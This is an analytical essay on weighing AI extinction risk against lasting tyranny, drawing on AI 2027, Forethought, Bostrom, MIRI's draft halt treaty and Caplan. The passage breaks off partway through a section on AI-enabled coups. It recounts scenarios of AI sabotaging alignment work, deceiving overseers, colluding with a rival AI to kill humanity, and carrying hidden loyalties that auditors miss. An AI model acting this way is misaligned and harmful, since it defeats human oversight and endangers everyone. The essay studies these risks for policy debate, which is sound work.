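# How People Weigh Extinction Risk from AI Against Concentration of Power

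## Extinction, lasting tyranny and why reducing one can raise the other

Artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at most tasks could kill everyone, or it could let a handful of people rule everyone else permanently. Some of the measures that researchers and governments have proposed against extinction may make tyranny more likely. The usual example is a plan to confine the most powerful AI to a single, closely guarded project. Having fewer developers may reduce the chance of a fatal mistake, but whoever runs the project would have no rivals. Whether someone favours such a plan depends on how bad and how probable they think each outcome is, and on what they expect the plan to do.

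### The two dangers

Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies. Existential risk also includes any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as lasting tyranny. An estimate of existential risk therefore cannot be used as an estimate of extinction risk.

Power is concentrated when a few people or organisations make the important decisions and others cannot check them. Concentration comes in degrees, and *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers the most extreme case, where a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Seizing one government would not be enough to reach that point, because no single institution makes all those decisions today. Concentrated power becomes lasting tyranny when nobody can any longer remove the person or small group who rules.

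In an AI takeover, AI systems whose goals differ from those of their developers seize control, though they need not kill everyone. Researchers call such systems misaligned, and they call the work of giving AI the intended goals alignment. In an AI-enabled human takeover, a few people seize control using AI that obeys them. An AI takeover happens because alignment failed, whereas a human takeover requires somebody to have succeeded at it. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a human takeover could plausibly be worse.

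People could also lose control without anyone seizing it and, at least at first, without anyone dying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI that replaces human labour and thought bit by bit could weaken voting, consumer choice and the other ways people influence the economy and the state.

### Central control and open weights

Under central control, one body or a few decide who may build or use the most powerful AI. A single national project is the strictest form. The opposite extreme is releasing open weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can run and alter the model and nobody can recall it. The think tank CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* credits open weights with preventing concentration of power but adds that they require strong defences against misuse. A world of several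 rival companies that keep their weights secret falls between these extremes, because development is dispersed but mostly closed.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if the West merged its efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Companies in a race lose ground when they spend time on safety, so a merger would remove one reason to hurry. Forethought expects this gain to be smaller than it first appears, because regulation could slow rival companies without a merger and companies sometimes compete to look safer. China might also respond to a merged American project by speeding up its own, which would leave the Americans racing as hard as before. A merger could raise or lower the risk of AI takeover.

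The effect on power is easier to predict. A single project would face no Western competitor with the expertise to expose misconduct, would have little commercial need to sell its best systems to outsiders, and would be closer to the US government. Forethought's heavily hedged best guess is that merging would do net harm for this reason. But even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an avowedly one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, concedes that dispersed development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

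Central control may lower extinction risk while raising the risk of tyranny, but a policy can also raise or lower both. A merger that provoked a fiercer race with China could raise both. Alignment audits, which examine what goals an AI system really has, could lower both, because they might find either a goal that arose by accident in training or a secret loyalty that somebody planted. 80,000 Hours gives audits as an example of a case with no trade-off.

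Other measures mainly reduce one danger. A contract between a company and a government can stop any one executive or official from gaining too much influence over a project, but it does little to stop an AI system that deceives all of them. Training AI to obey its operators reduces the risk of AI takeover but does nothing to restrain operators with bad aims. It may even embolden them, because people tempted to seize power might hold back if they feared the AI would turn on them, as 80,000 Hours observes. Some measures merely change who is likely to become a tyrant. Stricter government oversight of AI companies, for example, makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

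### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, includes both dangers. Its leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, builds Agent-4, a system that does AI research better than any human. In the autumn of 2027, the company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work on alignment. A whistleblower tells the press, and the US government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. China's best developer is two months behind OpenBrain. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story then splits into two endings.

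In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and the successor wins the trust of the government and the armed forces, partly because they fear losing to China. It then secretly makes a deal with the leading Chinese system, which is also misaligned, and the two design a joint replacement for themselves. In mid-2030 the replacement releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

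In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, but Agent-4 stays in use at first. OpenBrain shuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the system lying and shuts it down. The safer replacement is less capable, so OpenBrain loses its lead over China. To protect the company's position, the President invokes the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He effectively closes the five leading American competitors' AGI projects and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. Five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President, end up directing an obedient superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every intellectual task.

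*AI 2027* leaves open whether this second ending amounts to tyranny. The committee allows a mostly fair election in 2028, but according to the scenario, its members must eventually either give up their power or use the AI to subvert democracy. The scenario treats both outcomes as plausible, and if the members choose subversion, they could probably keep power indefinitely. In their introduction to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the endings more starkly, as extinction or an "irreversible concentration of power".

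The same small committee casts the deciding vote in both endings, so comparing them does not test central control against dispersed development. The slowdown ending does show a plausible way for caution to concentrate power. The leader loses its lead by being cautious, then absorbs its rivals to make up for it. The same ending includes a measure that helps with both risks. OpenBrain makes its new systems reason in readable English, which exposes misaligned plans and makes it harder for an insider to hide a secret loyalty. Kokotajlo and colleagues present all this as a forecast and say they do not recommend the choices made in either ending. They also call the slowdown's technical assumptions optimistic.

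### A model of the choice

A short calculation makes the trade-off explicit. Let x be the probability of extinction under some policy and t the probability of lasting tyranny, and treat the two as mutually exclusive. Let Lx and Lt stand for how bad each outcome would be. The policy's expected loss is then x·Lx + t·Lt. With C for central control and D for dispersed development, central control has the lower expected loss when

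(xD − xC) · Lx > (tC − tD) · Lt

The left side is the loss that central control avoids by making extinction less likely, and the right side is the loss it adds by making tyranny more likely. If central control does raise the risk of tyranny, dividing both sides shows that it is better only if Lt/Lx, the badness of tyranny relative to extinction, is below (xD − xC)/(tC − tD).

In an example with invented numbers, dispersed development carries a 10% risk of extinction and a 2% risk of tyranny, while central control carries 4% and 12%. Dispersed development still carries some risk of tyranny because rivalry may not last. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. Central control removes six percentage points of extinction risk and adds ten of tyranny, so the threshold is 6/10, meaning that central control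 is better only if tyranny is less than 0.6 times as bad as extinction.

If the extinction figures are lowered to 5% under dispersed development and 3% under central control, and the tyranny figures stay the same, central control removes only two percentage points of extinction risk but still adds ten points of tyranny risk. The threshold falls to 0.2.

Two people who both think tyranny is 0.4 times as bad as extinction can still support opposite policies if they disagree about how likely extinction is. With extinction scored at 100 and tyranny at 40, the person who accepts the higher extinction figures gets an expected loss of 8.8 for central control and 10.8 for dispersed development, and should favour central control. The person who accepts the lower figures gets 7.8 and 5.8, and should favour dispersed development.

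Another way to make this point is with an exchange rate, which is how much more of one risk a person would accept to reduce the other by a given amount. Both people would accept up to 2.5 points of tyranny risk to remove one point of extinction risk. Central control adds about 1.7 points of tyranny risk for each point of extinction risk it removes under the higher extinction figures, and five points under the lower ones.

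| Invented case | Extinction: dispersed → central | Tyranny: dispersed → central | Central control wins if Lt/Lx is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% → 4% | 2% → 12% | 0.6 |
| Extinction less likely | 5% → 3% | 2% → 12% | 0.2 |
| Central control provokes a foreign rival | 10% → 9% | 2% → 12% | 0.1 |
| Central control with strong checks | 10% → 4% | 2% → 5% | 2.0 |

This crude model omits an AI takeover that leaves people alive and the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though readers can add both with their own probabilities and losses. It also assumes that people are willing to accept more of one danger to reduce the other, so it doesn't fit someone who thinks it wrong to submit to a tyrant whatever the odds.

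### Three sources of disagreement

People can disagree about central control because they hold different values, assign different probabilities, or expect a policy to have different effects. In the model, the ratio Lt/Lx represents values. Some people think survival under tyranny would leave much worth having and others think it could be as bad as death or worse, a disagreement that evidence about AI would not settle.

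The probability of each danger on the present course, here meaning dispersed development, depends on how hard alignment is, how fast AI will improve and how well existing institutions would resist a seizure of power.

Beliefs about policy concern how much central control would change those chances, and people who agree about the danger can still disagree about this. In the table's third case, the risk of extinction on the present course is 10%, as in the starting case, but central control provokes a rival and barely lowers that risk, so the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.1. In the fourth case, binding checks constrain the single project, and central control is the better choice unless tyranny is at least twice as bad as extinction. Forethought doubts that such checks would hold and asks what would stop a project from ignoring them once it had enormous power.

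The worked example mixes probabilities with beliefs about policy, which are easy to confuse. In the starting case, central control cuts extinction risk by 60%, from 10% to 4%. If it had also cut the lower figure of 5% by 60%, the risk would have fallen to 2% and the threshold would have been 0.3. The rest of the threshold's fall, from 0.3 to 0.2, comes from a more pessimistic belief about how well central control works.

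People also disagree about what dispersing AI would do. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered that in the race ending nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, so handing out more copies would not have helped. They differ over whether loyal AI would exist in time, and neither has to prefer tyranny to extinction, or the reverse, to hold his position.

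A person's position on a policy is therefore poor evidence of their values. Someone who opposes a single AI project may fear dictatorship, think extinction is unlikely, or expect the project to be as reckless as the companies it would replace.

### Delay as a third option

A government might instead slow AI development for everyone. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, recommended a slowdown called Plan A in *AI 2040*. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to prevent runaway AI progress, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The plan is meant to reduce both dangers. The extra years go into alignment research, and companies publish how they train their models so that competitors in several countries catch up and no single group holds a decisive lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the argument that a slower timeline would reduce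 the risks of loss of control, concentrated power and job losses.

Delay requires someone with the power to enforce it. Plan A relies on about 99% of AI-relevant computing power being in data centres large enough for states to declare and inspect, as Rodriguez and Cox report. Each country would regulate its own companies and check on the other countries, with no single global regulator. If the deal broke down, the data centres built since its signing would have to be destroyed so that nobody could use the accumulated hardware to race ahead. This arrangement is much less centralised than one merged project, but governments that can forbid every company to train a stronger model still exercise central control, even if they build nothing themselves.

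People disagree about how intrusive enforcement must be. One critic of the plan argued that limits on data centres would fail if a researcher published a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic proposed security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. The AI Futures Project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though it was open to stricter measures if someone found a way to limit that harm. Its members put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo cites a risk of total catastrophe of roughly 15% even if it does.

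In the model, delay is another policy with its own x and t. If it carried a 5% risk of extinction and a 4% risk of tyranny (again, invented figures), it would beat both central and dispersed development in the starting case for anyone who thinks tyranny is between 0.125 and 2.5 times as bad as extinction. That range includes people who would otherwise disagree about whether development should be central or dispersed. But if enforcing the delay raised the risk of tyranny to 12%, the same as under central control, delay would be worse than central control whatever a person's values, because its risk of extinction would be one percentage point higher.

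## Arguments for accepting central control to prevent extinction

The idea that people should accept domination to avoid extinction is older than AI. In the 1950s Western intellectuals argued over whether Soviet rule would be better than nuclear war. People reduced the argument to two slogans, "better red than dead" and "better dead than red", and pollsters put the same choice to the public. The best-known exchange was between the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook. In July 1958 the American magazine *The New Leader* printed Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

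### Russell and Hook

Russell argued that a full-scale nuclear war might kill everyone, and that nothing can undo extinction. He thought worldwide Communist rule would be terrible, but earlier tyrannies had softened or collapsed, and survivors could hope that this one would too. If extinction and Communist rule were the only two possibilities, he preferred Communist rule, though someone can have that preference without wanting to surrender.

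Hannah Arendt, cited in the 1958 editorial *To the Summit—Reluctantly*, held that a man may choose between liberty and death for himself but not for the whole human race. Her argument counts against risking everyone's life for the sake of freedom. It less clearly supports submission, because nobody obviously has the authority to accept permanent subjection for everyone either.

Hook's reply was partly about values. Hook (1962) wrote that the issue at stake in the Cold War was human freedom, including the freedom to say no to tyranny and the freedom to be different. He also pointed out that if nuclear war is the greatest of all evils, the tyrant's character is irrelevant, so people who would submit to Khrushchev to avoid war would have had to submit to Stalin as well.

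Most of Hook's case, though, concerned the effects of each policy. He was convinced that there would be no nuclear war if the West was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He argued that promising to disarm alone if talks failed would only encourage the Kremlin to be unreasonable, and that the West might end up "both Red and Dead". He called it absurd to think that war and surrender were the only alternatives, because the balance of terror might hold until both sides agreed to controlled disarmament. Another contributor to the 1962 symposium *The Cold War and the West* rejected both slogans. This contributor thought the extreme choice might one day arise, but that it was pointless to make it in advance while other courses remained open.

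Soviet rule ended in 1991 without a nuclear war. Russell's supporters can cite this as an example of a tyranny that ended, while Hook's can credit deterrence for preventing the war.

Russell's earlier position is closer to current proposals for controlling AI than the one he defended against Hook. According to Perkins (1994), just after the Second World War, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, Russell hoped that an American threat of war could make the Soviet Union accept world government or international control of atomic energy. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve times between 1945 and 1949 that Russell called for pressure on the Soviets to sign the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for an international atomic authority. Russell later called this "the worst thing" he had ever said.

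### Kavka on choosing between disasters

Russell and Hook disagreed about probabilities that neither could measure. In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka asked what a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, should do when the probabilities can't be measured. As he described it, a superpower that gives up nuclear deterrence is more likely to be dominated by its rival than one that keeps deterrence is to end up in a nuclear war, but nuclear war would be the worse disaster.

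Kavka proposed a disaster avoidance principle for such cases. When the possible outcomes are all terrible and people can rank the probabilities but not measure them, they should choose the option that makes a disaster of any sort least likely. He took domination without deterrence to be likelier than war with it, so he concluded that deterrence was permissible. He thought that neither of two standard rules could plausibly settle the case. The expected utility rule multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so it needs figures that nobody has. The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it would require a country to give up deterrence even if war was very unlikely and domination almost certain.

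Kavka's reasoning therefore conflicts with Russell's ranking, but it does not automatically favour central control of AI. In the starting case of the earlier invented example, dispersed development has a 12% total risk of disaster (10% extinction and 2% tyranny) and central control has 16%, so the principle favours dispersal. If strong checks limit the tyranny risk under central control to 5%, its total risk falls to 9% and the principle favours central control.

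The principle is reasonable only if the two disasters are about equally bad. Someone who thinks extinction is a thousand times worse than domination should not ignore that difference just because the probabilities are vague.

### Parfit and the loss of future generations

The main argument that extinction is far worse than other catastrophes comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Psychologists have since tested his expectation about what most people think.

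In a world of 8 billion people, a war that killed 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion and leave 80 million alive. If only deaths count, going from peace to that war is 99 times as bad as going from that war to extinction. Parfit also counted the future that the survivors could build. The Earth may remain habitable for at least a billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If 80 million people could eventually rebuild, then killing them as well would destroy nearly all the history that civilisation might have had.

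This argument depends on three premises. The future must have a fair chance of being long. It must be good on balance, either because people's lives would be worth living or because of what they would achieve in science, art and morality. And it must be a loss when people who would have had good lives never exist, even though no particular person suffers that loss. Utilitarians who want to maximize total happiness readily accept the last premise, but many other people don't.

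Someone who doesn't believe that each additional life makes the world better can still think that extinction is worse than tyranny. Extinction would kill 8 billion people who want to live, whereas many of them might survive under a tyrant and some might live tolerably well. They might also want languages, sciences and traditions to continue. But without the value of all the additional future lives, they may think extinction is several times worse than tyranny rather than enormously worse. In that case, a small reduction in extinction risk would not justify a large increase in the risk of tyranny.

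Central control is harder to defend to people who hold that it is bad to create miserable lives but not good to create happy ones. They would count every future victim of a tyranny but none of the happy people whom extinction would prevent from existing.

Applying Parfit's comparison to AI requires a further step, because the survivors in his second outcome are free to rebuild, while the subjects of a permanent tyranny may not be. If a tyrant's world kept a tenth of the value of a good future, tyranny would lose nine tenths of what extinction loses. On the starting figures, central control would then be the worse choice, because it is better only when tyranny is less than 0.6 times as bad as extinction. A longer future increases both losses but leaves their ratio the same. So the size of the future cannot by itself show that people should accept tyranny to avoid extinction. It shows that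 they should if much of the future's value would survive the tyranny or return after it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what sort of government could prevent a technological catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks that luck rather than careful policy explains why nobody has drawn a black one.

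His main illustration is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but in this history a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. Governments could not have removed every piece of glass, and they could not have kept the secret for long because other physicists would have rediscovered it. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to destroy a city, they could have destroyed many cities.

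Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop nearly every serious crime, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when vital security interests are involved. People and states also have varied motives, with many acting from self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them.

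Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. This is far short of extinction, so someone could accept the hypothesis and still think that no technology is likely to kill everyone. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

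He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies:

| Type | Bostrom's example | How devastation happens | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few want to | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful states have strong incentives to do something devastating | Global governance |
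| 2b | Much worse global warming | Very many people each do a little harm for private gain | Global governance, with ordinary regulation |
| 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Everyone expects the technology to be safe, and everyone is wrong | More caution before using it |

A race to build superintelligence is one of his examples of Type 2a. The leading company or country may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless rival. Powerful AI that anyone could download and use to cause mass destruction would look more like Type 1.

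Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds them limited. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones may buy time, but it won't solve a lasting problem. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction wouldn't help much if one person would be enough to cause it. The remaining options are preventive policing and global governance.

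The policing could be extreme. In a scenario Bostrom calls the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. Governments might have to build such a system before they knew they needed it, because a dangerous discovery could give them only days or hours of warning.

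He concedes serious drawbacks. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and people who knew everything was on record might become timid and conventional. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". Even an unused system would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since somebody could later switch it on. He suggests technical safeguards, such as requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate, but leaves open how likely they are to work in practice.

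Bostrom also replies that a well-meant system that a government builds in calm times might forestall a worse one that it would otherwise build in a crisis. Even if the risk of totalitarianism did rise, he adds, protection against devastation might be worth that added risk. He does not claim that it is, and concludes only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) was more sceptical that technology is making the world so vulnerable and stressed the downsides of relying too heavily on governance.

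For AI, the case for mass surveillance depends largely on which type of vulnerability the technology creates. If the danger is a race between a few developers, the remedy is an agreement that binds them, and making everyone wear a camera would contribute little. Bostrom even thinks stronger domestic surveillance could worsen conflicts between states. The case for watching everyone is much stronger if ordinary people can build or run a catastrophic system on ordinary hardware.

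### What an enforced halt would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favours building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and then using it for an international halt. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives the details of the halt, which could last for decades.

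The United States and China would lead. They would initially form an Executive Council that acts by unanimous consent. A technical body under the council would do the monitoring. This arrangement is more centralised than the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which has no global regulator.

The draft treaty restricts training by the number of floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, it uses. Developers could do training runs below 10²² operations freely, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and larger runs would be banned. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the treaty's upper limit, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). People could keep using existing models.

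To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips would need about two years to reach the banned level of training. Private companies could keep their chips but would have to accept inspectors, cameras, measurements of power use, and reruns of declared work to check that they had described it truthfully. The monitoring could include a way for the Executive Council to switch chips off remotely. Chips would have to stay off if nobody could verify what they were doing.

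Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and can probably find those with 10,000, but that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their draft agreement therefore also relies on tracking new chips from the factory, on whistleblowers, and on short-notice inspections. Member states would offer whistleblowers asylum, and a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously, which as drafted seems to let the United States or China block an inspection of itself. The two countries would then have to use their own intelligence services to check on each other.

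The most intrusive provisions concern research. Countries would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and punish people who did it. Officials could interview researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors in selected organisations. The commentary on the draft suggests countries might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

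Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but think a limit on chips would fail without it. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, which would put it below the monitoring threshold. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the rate might be as high as 60-fold a year, which would shorten the period to just over one year. Without a research ban, ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to build dangerous AI. The halt would then fail unless personal computers were monitored, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would certainly be morally undesirable.

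Delay also makes enforcement more intrusive. The draft mostly controls training because, as of August 2025, existing AI did not clearly seem able to advance superintelligence research by itself. AI now does a growing share of research at the leading companies, so an agreement signed today might also have to monitor how people use existing models.

Members could impose sanctions on a country or group that tried to build superintelligence anyway and, as a last resort, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks against it. The treaty would presume that anyone who exceeded its limits on AI training without permission was trying to build superintelligence. Members would have to explain an attack publicly and end it once the forbidden activity stopped, and the Executive Council would review whether the force was necessary and proportionate.

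### Could governments abuse these powers?

A government could use a list of AI researchers to intimidate critics, or use the power to switch off chips to cripple a rival's economy. The United States and China could treat a competitor's legitimate project as a forbidden one. Smaller countries would have little recourse, because the Executive Council would initially contain only the United States and China.

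Scher and colleagues concede that centralising chips, monitoring training and tracking researchers could serve authoritarian ends, but they reply that the present course is much more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. A halt would prevent that and give societies time to prepare. They also propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries, and point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict nuclear research.

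The reply has some merit, but it fits poorly with MIRI's view of alignment. A few people can rule through a superintelligence only if it obeys them, and MIRI expects that the first superintelligences would not. The more confident someone is that superintelligence would kill everyone, the less tyranny they can expect a halt to prevent, though they already have an overwhelming reason to support one. The comparison with present trends matters most to people who think alignment will probably succeed, and for them a halt would offer less protection from extinction.

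A halt has one clear advantage over a single project to build superintelligence, because the enforcers would not have superintelligence either. This advantage may be temporary, since Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the halt, and someone would have to control that project. They suggest that world leaders might also insist on measures against concentrated power before lifting the halt.

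### Can people escape a tyranny later?

Extinction is permanent, and Russell's case depends on the claim that tyranny may not be. Tyrannies have ended before, but it is unclear whether one that had advanced AI would.

The length of the future helps Russell's argument here, though it did not help with Parfit's comparison. Suppose that a world tyranny has a 0.1% chance of ending in any given year. It would last 1,000 years on average, which is appalling for the people living under it but only a millionth of a billion years. It would have about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. If people could then build a good society, almost all of Parfit's future would still be ahead of them.

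That calculation assumes that the yearly chance never falls towards zero. Past rulers have died, quarrelled over the succession, lost wars to foreign rivals, or found that their soldiers would no longer shoot. AI could remove several of these weaknesses at once. Obedient machines could replace the soldiers and officials, and could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler dies. A world government would have no foreign rivals, as the economist Bryan Caplan also argues. Bostrom adds that such a regime might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way to live. The fall of the Soviet Union is weak evidence about how long such a regime would last, because the Soviet Union had powerful rivals and its people could see how others lived.

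A tyranny could also end in extinction. The regime might stumble into a war or build a misaligned system of its own, and people would have lived under tyranny first.

The case for central control is stronger if some tyrannies would eventually fall. Suppose that the tyranny figures in the starting case, 2% under dispersed development and 12% under central control, cover every seizure of world power, and that half of those regimes would eventually fall and be followed by a good future. The risk of lasting tyranny is then 1% under dispersed development and 6% under central control. Central control adds five percentage points to that risk instead of ten, so it is the better choice unless lasting tyranny is more than 1.2 times as bad as extinction. This ignores the harm done before the regimes fall. The threshold in the starting case was 0.6, and it stays there if AI makes such regimes impossible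 to remove.

Russell's argument is a stronger defence of a temporary halt than of putting one group in charge of building superintelligence. Officials who abused a halt would have to govern with human staff and existing AI. The draft treaty also lets a country leave after 12 months' notice, although the country would first have to give up the means to build superintelligence. The rulers of a successful superintelligence project might face no such limits.

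## Arguments that lasting human tyranny could be as bad as extinction

Russell thought Communist rule was the lesser evil partly because he expected it to soften or collapse one day. The economist Bryan Caplan examined that kind of hope in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He asked whether the totalitarian states of the twentieth century fell because such states cannot last, or because of accidents that a future regime could avoid. He concluded that they could have lasted much longer.

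### Why totalitarian states ended

Caplan uses "totalitarian" only for governments that try to remake their subjects as well as rule them. By his count, such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, mostly in China, Germany and the Soviet Union. Ordinary authoritarian governments demand less of people and, he notes, have often lasted a long time.

Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years, but only a crushing military defeat ended it. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he would have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their systems changed when new leaders took over. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming, and Gorbachev began modest reforms that he then lost control of.

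In Caplan's account, these changes came because the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. They had lost faith because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Economic failure does not explain the changes, since Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions of their subjects starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. A regime can hide how much better life is in freer countries by sealing its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and falls behind rivals that may eventually overthrow it.

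A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. It could stagnate for centuries without another country overtaking it, and its officials would have no freer country to compare it with. A world divided between a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable.

The historical evidence for all this is thin. Caplan himself treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as practically a single observation.

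### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan expected technology to help tyrannies more with succession than with policing. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so he thought better surveillance would add little. The people who endangered the regime were secret sceptics within the party. Brain scans might expose them, and genetic screening might keep independent-minded people out of the party or prevent their birth. Longer lives for rulers would postpone succession, perhaps permanently.

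He then estimated the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
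| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan admits that these figures involve a lot of guesswork. Much of his worry is about world government, which he thinks would make the outcome 250 times as likely as it would be if the number of countries held steady. He puts the risk at 25% under a world government and 5% overall, which implies that he gave world government itself a chance of at most 20%. A regime that lasts a thousand years might still fall later, so his estimate for a permanent tyranny would have to be lower.

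According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, to become stable, a totalitarian regime would first have to dominate much of the world, and then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home, and political and social change.

Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doom could persuade people to accept a world government that later turns totalitarian. He concedes that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. He therefore disagrees with supporters of central control mostly about how likely these outcomes are, although he also wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction.

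Caplan gave little thought to AI. Bostrom had suggested in *What is a Singleton?* (2006) that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate the others. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that a country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to do this.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways AI could remove a would-be ruler's need for these people. In all three, AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

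AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions, when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Robots would have that loyalty only if somebody trained them to. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority, so in some situations the robots follow illegal orders.

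AI could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company might replace the staff with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to that one person. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the army might eventually buy systems with the same secret loyalty. Outside auditors might miss it, particularly if the company's AI was much better than theirs.

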